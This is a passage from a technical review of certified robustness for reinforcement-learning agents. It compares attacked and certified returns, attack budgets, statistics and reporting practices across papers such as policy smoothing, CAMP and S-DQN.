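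Wu and colleagues also found that agents with the same return under attack could have very different certificates. These gaps may reflect real differences in robustness that PGD was too weak to reveal, or the bounds may have been looser for some agents. The paper concludes that certification matters because attacks alone can't separate such agents. That is reasonable if the aim is to know what return an agent is guaranteed, but the agent with the higher certificate doesn't necessarily have the better worst case.

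Their PGD attack also ignored the smoothing noise, and later results suggest that this makes it much weaker against smoothed agents. For the tree search, however, the bound equaled the attacked return over a wide range of budgets. Where the two were equal, the worst-case return is known exactly for that starting state, at the certificate's confidence level, even if the attack was weak.

### Policy smoothing and the single noise draw

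Kumar and colleagues designed an attack for a total budget, so it has to select which steps to perturb. At each step, it targets only actions whose Q-value is below the best action's by at least a set threshold. For each of these actions, it uses PGD to search for a perturbation that makes the agent choose it, stopping as soon as one works. It then applies the perturbation that leads to the lowest Q-value and keeps the rest of the budget for later steps. If no perturbation works, it keeps the whole budget. For example, with a budget of 0.5, a perturbation of length 0.3 leaves √(0.5² − 0.3²) = 0.4.

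The best threshold depends on the game, so they tried several and reported the lowest average return at each budget. Each average covers 1,000 episodes, or 250 on Mountain Car. For the DDPG agent on Mountain Car, whose actions are continuous, the attack lowers the Q-value of the agent's action, with a penalty for larger perturbations.

This attack left undefended agents on one-round Pong and CartPole with lower returns than the smoothed agents' certificates guarantee. A stronger attack could only lower the undefended agents' returns further, so at the attack budgets where this happened, the smoothed agent's worst case is better than the undefended agent's, apart from sampling error.

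To attack the smoothed agents, Kumar and colleagues averaged each Q-value over 128 noisy copies of the observation, using the same 128 noise draws throughout the search. The attack did far less damage than the certificates allow.

The attack may be weak because it works on average Q-values, while the agent acts on a single noise draw. Suppose, for illustration, that the attack changes the average Q-values from 5.0 for the right move and 4.0 for the wrong one to 4.49 and 4.50. The wrong move now has the higher average, so the search stops. If the noise typically shifts the difference between the two Q-values by 1, the agent will still make the right move about half the time. Pushing the averages further apart would make the agent choose the wrong move more often, but it would use more of the attack's budget.

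The certificate is probably also loose, at least in longer games such as full Pong.

### CAMP under PGD and AutoPGD

*CAMP in the Odyssey* adapts this attack and runs it with both PGD and AutoPGD, averaging returns over 1,000 episodes. The AutoPGD version omits the usual random starting point because it would have used up the budget too quickly, and begins with a small step of 5% of the budget, or 50% on Bank Heist. It may do more damage than PGD because the smaller steps save budget for later in the episode.

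In most tests, agents trained with CAMP kept higher returns than agents trained on Gaussian noise alone. The difference was clearest on Highway, where agents trained on noise alone degraded badly at total budgets of 0.4 and above, while CAMP agents trained with noise were unaffected. On Bank Heist, the returns of agents trained on noise alone also fell quickly as the budget grew.

The Atari agents resisted both attacks better than the others, but the budgets were small. The largest, 0.35 for the whole episode, is enough to shift every pixel by 1/255 in only about one frame. The attack that beat Zhang and colleagues' undefended Pong agent could shift every pixel by that much in every frame.

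All the attacked returns were higher than the certified ones. According to the paper, this is because a certificate covers the worst case, and because the attacks use their budget from the first step instead of saving it for the steps where it would reduce the agent's return most. The scripts released with the paper label their CartPole plots "threshold=0", which fits the second reason. With a threshold of zero, the attack acts whenever it can make the agent take a slightly worse action. Early in a CartPole episode the pole is nearly upright, so a wrong push is easy to cause and easy to correct. Kumar and colleagues used thresholds from 4 to 10 for their five-frame CartPole agents.

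A second difference, which may matter more, is that the attack algorithm as printed adds no smoothing noise before the agent acts. If the experiments followed it, the attacked agents ran without noise, so the certificates don't apply to them. The attacked returns would then show that CAMP training makes the network itself more robust, but not how tight the certificates are.

### S-DQN and S-PPO: training the smoothed agent to see through the noise

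Sun and colleagues argue that earlier smoothed agents performed poorly even without an attacker, and that tests with unsuitable attacks made them look more robust than they were.

Their Atari results support the first claim at the noise levels they chose. With σ = 0.1, RADIAL-DQN fell from a clean return of 21 to −21 in Pong and from 32.6 to 22.2 in Freeway. In Road Runner, with σ = 0.05, it fell from 39,620 to 13,420. Four differently trained agents all scored exactly 22.2 in Freeway with noise, and three of them stayed near 22 at every attack budget. These agents probably could not make out the screen through the noise and kept moving up, so their stable scores are not evidence of skill.

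The comparison is harsher on earlier work than it should be. Kumar and colleagues added noise during training as well as testing, though Sun and colleagues say that earlier methods added it only at test time. The earlier agents in Sun and colleagues' tables are robust agents that hadn't trained on noise. For Pong, σ = 0.1 is also more than three times the top of the range that Wu and colleagues found suitable for almost all methods.

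The evidence for their second claim is stronger. Their Smoothed Attack adds newly sampled smoothing noise at each step of the gradient search, so it searches for perturbations that still work after the agent adds its own noise. The table compares it with the ordinary attacks on S-DQN, their smoothed Atari agent, at a per-step l-infinity budget of 0.05. Each of their Atari averages covers five episodes.

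| Game | Clean | PGD | PGD with noise | PA-AD | PA-AD with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.4 | 19.4 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 18.6 |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 32.0 | 6.6 | 19.8 | 13.0 |
| Road Runner | 47,480 | 17,740 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

S-DQN would have seemed nearly unbeatable in Freeway if it had been tested only with ordinary PGD. Sun and colleagues did not compare their attack with Kumar and colleagues' earlier attack, which accounted for the noise by averaging. On Sun and colleagues' continuous-control agents, the attacks did similar damage with and without the noise.

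S-DQN handles noise by passing each observation through a denoiser, a second network placed before a trained Q-network that stays fixed. Training moves the denoiser's output closer to the true observation, and the Q-values computed from that output closer to the usual Q-learning target. The target is computed from observations without noise, which keeps it accurate. Training took about 12 hours, compared with 17 for RADIAL-DQN and 40 for SA-DQN. Without the denoiser, the agent scored −21 in Pong and 0 in Freeway.

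S-DQN chooses an action by making several noisy copies of the observation, denoising each one and taking a vote over the best action for each copy. The vote shares replace the rescaled Q-values in the formula for the certified radius. They always lie between 0 and 1, which removes the need to estimate the range of the Q-values.

Using a narrower range of Q-values helps most when there are few copies. Sun and colleagues give an example with 100 copies and σ = 0.1, in which two actions have average Q-values of 3 and −3. CROP's formula gives a radius of 0.007 if the range is −10 to 10 and 0.086 if it is −3.5 to 3.5. Sun and colleagues also warn that CROP's radius is too large when the estimated range is too narrow, but this is incorrect because Wu and colleagues clip the Q-values to the range.

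With 100 copies, S-DQN built on a RADIAL network had average radii of 0.104 in Pong, 0.113 in Freeway and 0.058 in Road Runner. The sample size limits these radii, because 100 unanimous votes can certify at most 0.116 at σ = 0.1 and 0.058 at σ = 0.05. The RADIAL agent with CROP's averaging had a radius of zero in all three games. Wu and colleagues used 10,000 copies, and with only 100 the margin for sampling error exceeds most gaps between Q-values.

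S-PPO handles continuous actions by running the policy on many noisy copies of the observation and taking the median of each torque, both in training and in use. It needs no denoiser because PPO agents tolerate noise better. An attacker can move the median only to a nearby percentile of the noisy outputs. With σ = 0.2 and an l2 perturbation of 0.1, the torque stays between the 31st and 69th percentiles, apart from sampling error. Sun and colleagues also combined S-PPO with earlier robust training methods, including the penalty from SA-PPO.

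### Clean, attacked and certified returns side by side

The next table gives the Atari results. The attacked return is the lower of the average returns under PGD and PA-AD at an l-infinity budget of 0.05. The attacks include noise wherever the agent uses it. The certified figures are for per-step l2 budgets of 0.001 and 0.005.

| Game and agent | Clean | Attacked | Certified, 0.001 | Certified, 0.005 |
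|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, S-DQN | 20.4 | 18.4 | 18 | 14 |
| Pong, S-DQN on RADIAL | 21.0 | 14.0 | 20 | 18 |
| Pong, RADIAL with noise added | −21.0 | −21.0 | −21 | −21 |
| Pong, RADIAL without noise | 21.0 | −21.0 | none | none |
| Freeway, S-DQN | 34.0 | 6.6 | 31 | 28 |
| Freeway, S-DQN on RADIAL | 33.0 | 32.0 | 31 | 28 |
| Freeway, RADIAL with noise added | 22.2 | 21.8 | 20 | 19 |
| Freeway, RADIAL without noise | 32.6 | 21.0 | none | none |
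| Road Runner, S-DQN | 47,480 | 0 | 32,215 | 18,001 |
| Road Runner, S-DQN on RADIAL | 39,380 | 11,220 | 36,200 | 14,001 |
| Road Runner, RADIAL with noise added | 13,420 | 3,180 | 9,400 | 2,100 |
| Road Runner, RADIAL without noise | 39,620 | 620 | none | none |

With its denoiser, S-DQN on RADIAL kept a clean return close to the original agent's and did far better under attack in all three games.

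Several returns under attack are lower than the certified returns, which would be impossible if both columns described the same threat. The attack's l-infinity budget of 0.05 on an 84×84 frame allows a perturbation with an l2 norm of up to 4.2, which is 840 times the largest certified budget. CAROL's attack and certificate figures had a similar but much smaller mismatch.

The two columns are also for different agents. The attacked S-DQN votes over several noisy copies, while the certified returns come from 1,000 episodes with one copy per step. In Pong, S-DQN's clean return was 18.2 with one copy and 21.0 with 100.

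The Road Runner certificates at a budget of 0.005 per step are unproven. Over 2,500 steps, that budget adds up to 0.25, or 5σ, and a valid bound on the median return would then need more than 10 million episodes. The evaluation used 1,000, and the reported figures are within one point of the lowest return among them. The certificates fail because the method allows for sampling error before applying the attacker's shift, when it should do so afterwards. This does no harm at 0.001, but in Pong and Freeway it makes the figures at 0.005 less certain than the stated 95%.

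This problem is not serious for the robots' certificates, since their largest shift is about 1.6σ. The robots' attacked return is the lowest under the four attacks, again at 0.075 per step. Their certified return is for a per-step l2 budget of 0.01 over 1,000 steps. Sun and colleagues trained each type of agent 15 times and reported the median agent.

| Robot and agent | Clean | Attacked | Certified |
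|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, S-PPO | 4,552 | 944 | 2,189 |
| Walker2d, S-PPO with the SA-PPO penalty | 4,566 | 4,026 | 4,420 |
| Walker2d, SA-PPO with noise added | 4,290 | 717 | 1,839 |
| Hopper, S-PPO | 3,583 | 995 | 1,206 |
| Hopper, S-PPO with the SA-PPO penalty | 2,894 | 1,523 | 2,661 |
| Hopper, SA-PPO with noise added | 2,354 | 1,059 | 1,212 |

S-PPO with the SA-PPO penalty has the best certificate on both robots, and on Walker2d it lost only 12% of its return to attacks about 31 times as large as the certified budget. On Hopper, though, an S-PPO agent trained against a learned adversary had the best return under attack (1,752). Its certified return was 1,217, less than half the 2,661 of the version with the SA-PPO penalty. Which of the two is more robust may well depend on the size of the attack.

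Certification also takes much less computing time than a thorough attack. Sun and colleagues' 1,000 certification episodes would take about half an hour at the speed they report for one noisy copy per step on Walker2d. The 2026 attack sweeps take 1,382 CPU-hours for one method on one robot.

### What the gap between the two numbers can tell

The gap between certified and attacked returns is meaningful only if both are for the same agent, with the same noise, number of copies, budget and number of steps. Both must also be the same statistic, since a certified median can exceed an attacked mean without contradiction. Of the comparisons here, those by Kumar and colleagues best meet these conditions.

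When the certificate's conditions hold, an attacked return clearly below the certified one means that the proof or the code is wrong, or that the sample was unlucky. If the two returns are equal, that value is the worst-case return. If there is a wide gap, the certificate may be loose, the attack may be weak, or both, and the size of the gap doesn't show which. An estimate such as the greedy worst-case reward can't show this either, because it may be above or below the true value.

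A gap between certified and attacked returns can also leave it unclear which of two agents is more robust. In an invented example, agent A has a certified return of 60 and an attacked return of 140, while agent B has 100 and 120. A's worst case could be anywhere from 60 to 140 and B's anywhere from 100 to 120, so either agent may be more robust. If a stronger attack reduced A's return to 90, B would be proved more robust, because its certified return is 100.

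## Can certified numbers from different papers be compared?

Certified numbers from different papers usually cannot be compared. Two certified returns are directly comparable only if they share the attacker's budget, the version of the task, the statistic and the kind of agent, and papers in this field seldom match on all four. Comparisons within one paper are sounder because one team certifies every agent the same way.

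### Converting the budgets

Bound-propagation papers usually allow a shift of 1/255 in every pixel at every step. On an 84×84 frame, this shift has an l2 length of 84/255, or about 0.33. Over a 100-frame round of Pong, the length grows by a factor of √100, to about 3.3.

*CAMP in the Odyssey* reports its clearest gains on Pong at total budgets of up to 0.25, which is 0.08 of one grey level per pixel when spread evenly over the same frames. The attacker with the per-pixel limit can make a perturbation 13 times as long as that budget allows.

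Each attacker can make changes that the other cannot. An attacker with a total budget of 0.25 can use it all on one pixel of one frame and change that pixel by 64 grey levels, which the per-pixel limit forbids.

Two conversions are always safe. Let d be the number of entries in an observation and H the number of steps.

- A certificate for a total l2 budget B also holds for a limit of B/√(dH) on every entry at every step.
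- A certificate for a limit of ε on every entry at every step also holds for a total l2 budget of ε, because no single entry can change by more than the whole budget.

For a round of Pong, √(dH) is 840, so a certificate at a total budget of 0.25 covers a per-pixel limit of only 0.0003, a thirteenth of 1/255. In the other direction, a certificate at 1/255 per pixel covers a total budget of 0.004, about a sixtieth of 0.25. Both conversions are correct, but they lose most of the guarantee.

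The table puts some of the budgets in this field on a common scale. The first row is for one round of Pong.

| Task and method | Published budget | Largest combined l2 length | Even spread, per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, RADIAL, 100 frames | 1/255 per pixel at every step | 3.3 | 1 grey level |
| Pong, CAMP, 100 frames | 0.25 in total | 0.25 | 0.08 grey levels |
| Freeway, CROP-LoRE, 200 steps | l2 length of 1.2 at every step | 17 | 3.6 grey levels |
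| Freeway, CAMP, 250 steps | 0.40 in total | 0.40 | 0.08 grey levels |
| CartPole, attack on CARRL, 200 steps | 0.075 per entry at every step | 2.1 | 0.075 |
| CartPole, CAMP, 200 steps | 1.0 in total | 1.0 | 0.035 |

Units can also mislead. *CAMP in the Odyssey* gives σ for the Atari games as 12.75 and 25.5 in its text and as 0.05 and 0.1 in its plots. These are the same noise levels, on pixel scales of 0 to 255 and 0 to 1. On CartPole, a budget of 0.2 is large only because the simulator reports the pole's angle in radians. 0.2 degrees would be a sixtieth of the maximum lean.

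Certified numbers also depend on how a paper treats stacked frames. Kumar and colleagues let the attacker alter each frame only when it arrives, so one change affects four decisions on Atari and five on five-frame CartPole. Another paper might treat the whole stack as a new observation at each step. The attacker could then alter old frames again, but keeping a change in place would count against the attack budget at every step. Holding a change of length 0.1 through four decisions would use √(4 × 0.1²) = 0.2 of the budget instead of 0.1. Under a per-pixel limit, letting the attacker alter four frames instead of one doubles the maximum l2 length of the change at each step, from 0.33 to 0.66.

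### Which version of the task?

Suppose an agent never drops the pole in 10,000 noisy episodes. At a total budget of 2σ, the step-by-step method certifies a mean return of about 175 for this agent on the older, 200-step version of CartPole and about 434 on the newer, 500-step version, both 87% of the maximum. An agent that always drops the pole at step 250 would have the same certified return of 175 on the older version, because the episode ends before it fails, but only 217 on the newer one.

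On Freeway, CAMP's noise-free agents score 4.00 under a 250-frame cap. That is the same rate as 32 points in 2,000 steps, so it is consistent with the 30 to 34 points that agents score in a full game. CAMP also caps Bank Heist at 250 frames, so its returns on that game cannot be compared with the 1,349.5 that Oikarinen and colleagues report for RADIAL-DQN.

Pong differs between papers in both length and difficulty. Oikarinen and colleagues' agents won every full game 21–0 without an attack. In CAMP's one-round version, the noise-free agent won 91% of rounds and the baseline 90%, perhaps partly because that version randomly repeats actions. The win rate without an attack has a large effect on the certificate. At an attack budget of σ, an agent that wins 91% of noisy rounds has a certified win chance of 63%, while one with a proved win chance of 99.97% without an attack has a certified chance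 of 99%.

The repeated actions, often called sticky actions, are meant to stop an agent from memorising a winning sequence of moves. CAMP used them in Pong and Freeway but not in Bank Heist, and the search method of Wu and colleagues can't use them. A high certificate on a deterministic game may therefore come partly from memorised moves.

Rescaled rewards can make a certified number impossible to interpret. Li and colleagues rescale the rewards on CartPole and Lunar Lander without giving the constants. If the scaling made a perfect score equal to 1, a bound of 0.6 would mean 120 steps in the older version of CartPole and 300 in the newer one.

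Discounting has a similar effect. Kumar et al. and CAMP train their agents with a discount factor of 0.99 but certify the undiscounted return. A perfect 200-step CartPole episode has an undiscounted return of 200, but its discounted return would be only 86.6.

The starting conditions matter as well. Oikarinen and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels in ProcGen, a set of games that generate their own levels, and tested them on the full range of levels. Without an attack, RADIAL-PPO's return fell from 6.59 on the training levels to 3.85 on the full range in Jumper, and from 28.03 to 26.08 in Fruitbot. Certificates from the 200 training levels would not apply to the others.

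### Mean, median or minimum

A hypothetical CartPole agent scores 200 in 90% of noisy episodes and 20 in the rest. The table shows what the policy smoothing formula certifies for it, ignoring sampling error.

| Total budget | Certified mean | Certified median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 182 | 200 |
| σ | 130 | 200 |
| 1.5σ | 94 | 20 |

The certified median looks far better than the certified mean at a budget of σ and far worse at 1.5σ, although the agent and the proof are the same. A paper that reports medians at small budgets will therefore appear stronger than one that reports means.

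The search methods compute a certified minimum for one starting state at a time, so one paper's minimum from an easy starting state can be higher than another paper's mean over all starting states.

The number of episodes and the choice of inequality can change the result even more. The next table is for a total budget of 2σ and an agent that wins every noisy episode in the sample.

| Episodes | Confidence | Inequality | Certified win chance |
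|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | Clopper–Pearson | 77% |
| 10,000 | 95% | Clopper–Pearson | 92% |
| 10,000 | 99% | Clopper–Pearson | 91% |
| 10,000 | 95% | DKW | 58% |

Moving from 95% to 99% confidence costs very little. Running a tenth of the episodes costs 15 points, and using DKW costs 34.

This explains part of the contrast between one-round and full Pong. For a flawless sample of full games, DKW gives a certified return of 3.5 at 2σ, which is 58% of the way from −21 to 21. The certified win chance in one round is 92%, and for this ideal agent the whole gap between 58% and 92% comes from the inequality. *CAMP in the Odyssey* also uses both inequalities, Clopper–Pearson for CartPole and Pong and DKW for Highway, Freeway and Bank Heist, so its curves for different games are not equally tight.

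A deployed agent has a single σ, so taking the highest of the curves for different σ at each budget combines results from several agents.

### One trained network or several

Training twice with the same method can produce very different agents. Kumar and colleagues trained one network per setting on Pong and CartPole but kept the best of five on Freeway, while Sun, Gao and Weng reported the median of 15.

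Suppose a method's certified return is normally distributed across training runs, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20 (invented figures). The best of five runs will then average about 123, and the median of 15 about 100. This difference of 23 is as large as many improvements that papers report for new methods.

Choosing the best network by its validation result doesn't invalidate the certificate if the certification episodes are new. The certificate then holds for that network, but it is weak evidence of what the next training run will produce. Choosing the network with the best certificate is riskier, because each certificate has a chance of error. With five candidates, each certificate would need 99% confidence for the chosen one to have 95%.

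Results can also change when another team repeats the work. *CAMP in the Odyssey* reports that its baseline, which uses the training method of Kumar and colleagues, had different certified returns and returns under attack from theirs. The paper suggests two possible causes, a different software library and pixel values that run from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 255.

Attacked returns show how large such differences can be. Four papers report the return of SA-PPO on Hopper under the MAD attack at a budget of 0.075. Zhang and colleagues got 3,443, Yang and colleagues 3,214, Oikarinen and colleagues 3,165, and Sun, Gao and Weng 2,587. Oikarinen and colleagues trained for about twice as many steps as Zhang and colleagues, which may account for part of the spread.

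### Leaderboards, code and shared benchmarks

Wu and colleagues put all their results on a website, the CROP leaderboard, alongside their ICLR 2022 paper. They hoped that later work would certify more methods and tasks in the same framework. The two later papers that train agents for better certificates didn't do this. *CAMP in the Odyssey* and Li and colleagues' paper both cite CROP, but each compares its agents only with baselines trained for that paper.

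The leaderboard's per-step budget is one obstacle to comparison, but a minor one for the median bound. A researcher could compute a CROP-GRe median from the noisy returns of a policy smoothing experiment without running new episodes.

Released code helps comparison more than published curves do, because other researchers can run their own certification on the same agent. Oikarinen and colleagues released their code, but they could not run their own certification on an earlier method, RS-DQN, because its inventors had released neither code nor models. Their results table therefore lacks RS-DQN's results at the larger attack budgets, its greedy worst-case reward and its action certification rate.

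The code for CAMP comes with four scripts that repeat the single-frame CartPole experiment at σ = 0.2. Training and certifying the agents takes about 2.5 hours, and attacking them takes another 2. Other tasks require changing the settings by hand. The researchers warn that DQN training can be highly unstable and that agents trained on different graphics cards may differ in quality. Releasing the trained networks would remove that source of variation.

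Robust Gymnasium, a 2025 software suite, lets researchers disturb an agent's observations, actions, rewards and environment on more than sixty tasks. It measures the return agents keep under these disturbances, so its scores are attacked returns, not certified ones. VNN-COMP does test proofs, and it gives every entrant the same networks and properties to verify, but mostly for a single pass through a network. A benchmark for certified returns could likewise fix the trained agents, the task versions and the budgets.

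### What a paper should state

A reader needs seven pieces of information to reproduce a certified return.

1. The exact task version, its step limit, and any change to the rewards, with the constants.
2. The scale of the observations, the number of stacked frames, and whether the attacker can alter old frames again.
3. The norm and size of the budget, and whether it applies per step or in total.
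4. The agent that the certificate covers, including σ and the number of noise draws per decision.
5. The statistic (mean, percentile, minimum or utility) and the discount factor.
6. The number of episodes, the confidence level and the inequality.
7. The number of training runs and the rule for choosing among them.

The table applies this list to the 2025 and 2026 papers.

| Item | *CAMP in the Odyssey* | Li and colleagues |
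|---|---|---|
| 1. Task | complete | no version, step limit or scaling constants |
| 2. Observations | scale and frames given, rule for old frames missing | no rescaling or stacking mentioned |
| 3. Budget | total l2 | total l1 or l2 |
| 4. Agent | σ and one draw per decision | σ given, number of draws unclear |
| 5. Statistic | mean, undiscounted | exponential utility, discount factor missing |
| 6. Sampling | 10,000 episodes, confidence level missing | 99% confidence, number of episodes missing |
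| 7. Training runs | number missing | number missing |

CAMP's gaps are small, and its code can fill some of them. However, the CartPole agents start learning after 10,000 steps according to the main text, but after 1,000 according to the appendix.

The paper by Li and colleagues has more serious gaps. It doesn't report the number of episodes, which matters because the sampling margin is about 5% of the relevant range with 1,000 episodes and 1.6% with 10,000. It is also unclear which agent they certify. Their definitions describe both an agent that acts on one noisy observation and a Q-function that averages over the noise, and the printed procedure feeds a noisy observation into the averaged function.

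The same procedure has an error in how it scores an episode. It should add up the rewards and then take exp(β × return) once, but as printed it applies the exponential to the running total after every step. With β = −0.5 and a reward of 1 per step, the score after two steps should be 0.37, but the printed version gives 0.45. As episodes get longer, the correct score falls towards zero, while the printed one settles near 0.48. The error is probably only in the write-up, but a reader would need the code to be sure.

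### What each metric proves

Methods that sound alike can provide quite different guarantees. The table covers the main metrics. Those that rely on random sampling also have a confidence level.

| Metric | What it proves | For which agent | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action certification rate | the action stays the same at this share of the visited states | the trained network without noise | per step, usually l-infinity |
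| Certified radius, CROP-LoAct | the action stays the same at one state | one that averages clipped Q-values over noise | per step, l2 |
| CARRL's bound | a limit on the loss in the network's own Q-values, not in return | one that picks the action with the highest lower bound | per step, with an allowance for each input |
| Certified mean, policy smoothing and CAMP | a lower bound on the mean return | one that acts on a single noisy draw | total, l2 |
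| Certified mean, *ReCePS* | a lower bound on the mean return, if the lowest possible return is set correctly | one that acts on a single noisy draw | total, l1 or l2 |
| Certified utility, Li and colleagues | a lower bound on a risk-averse score, under the same condition | one that acts on a single noisy draw | total, l1 or l2 |
| Certified median, CROP-GRe | at least half of attacked episodes reach this return | one that acts on a single noisy draw | per step, l2, for a fixed episode length |
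| Lowest return, CROP-LoRE | no attack gives a lower return from one starting state in a deterministic game | one that averages clipped Q-values over noise | per step, l2 |
| Absolute worst-case reward | no attack gives a lower return from one starting state in a deterministic game | a deterministic network without noise | per step, usually l-infinity |
| Greedy worst-case reward | nothing, unless every action along the way has a certificate | a deterministic network without noise | per step, usually l-infinity |
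| Provable return, CAROL | a lower bound on the mean return in a learned model of the task | the trained network without noise | per step, l-infinity |
| Certified return, COPA | no poisoning gives a lower return from one starting state in a deterministic game | one that takes a vote among many policies | number of trajectories added or removed |
| Certified return, differential privacy | a lower bound on the mean return, averaged over possible training runs | any policy from the noisy training, on average | number of trajectories or transitions changed |
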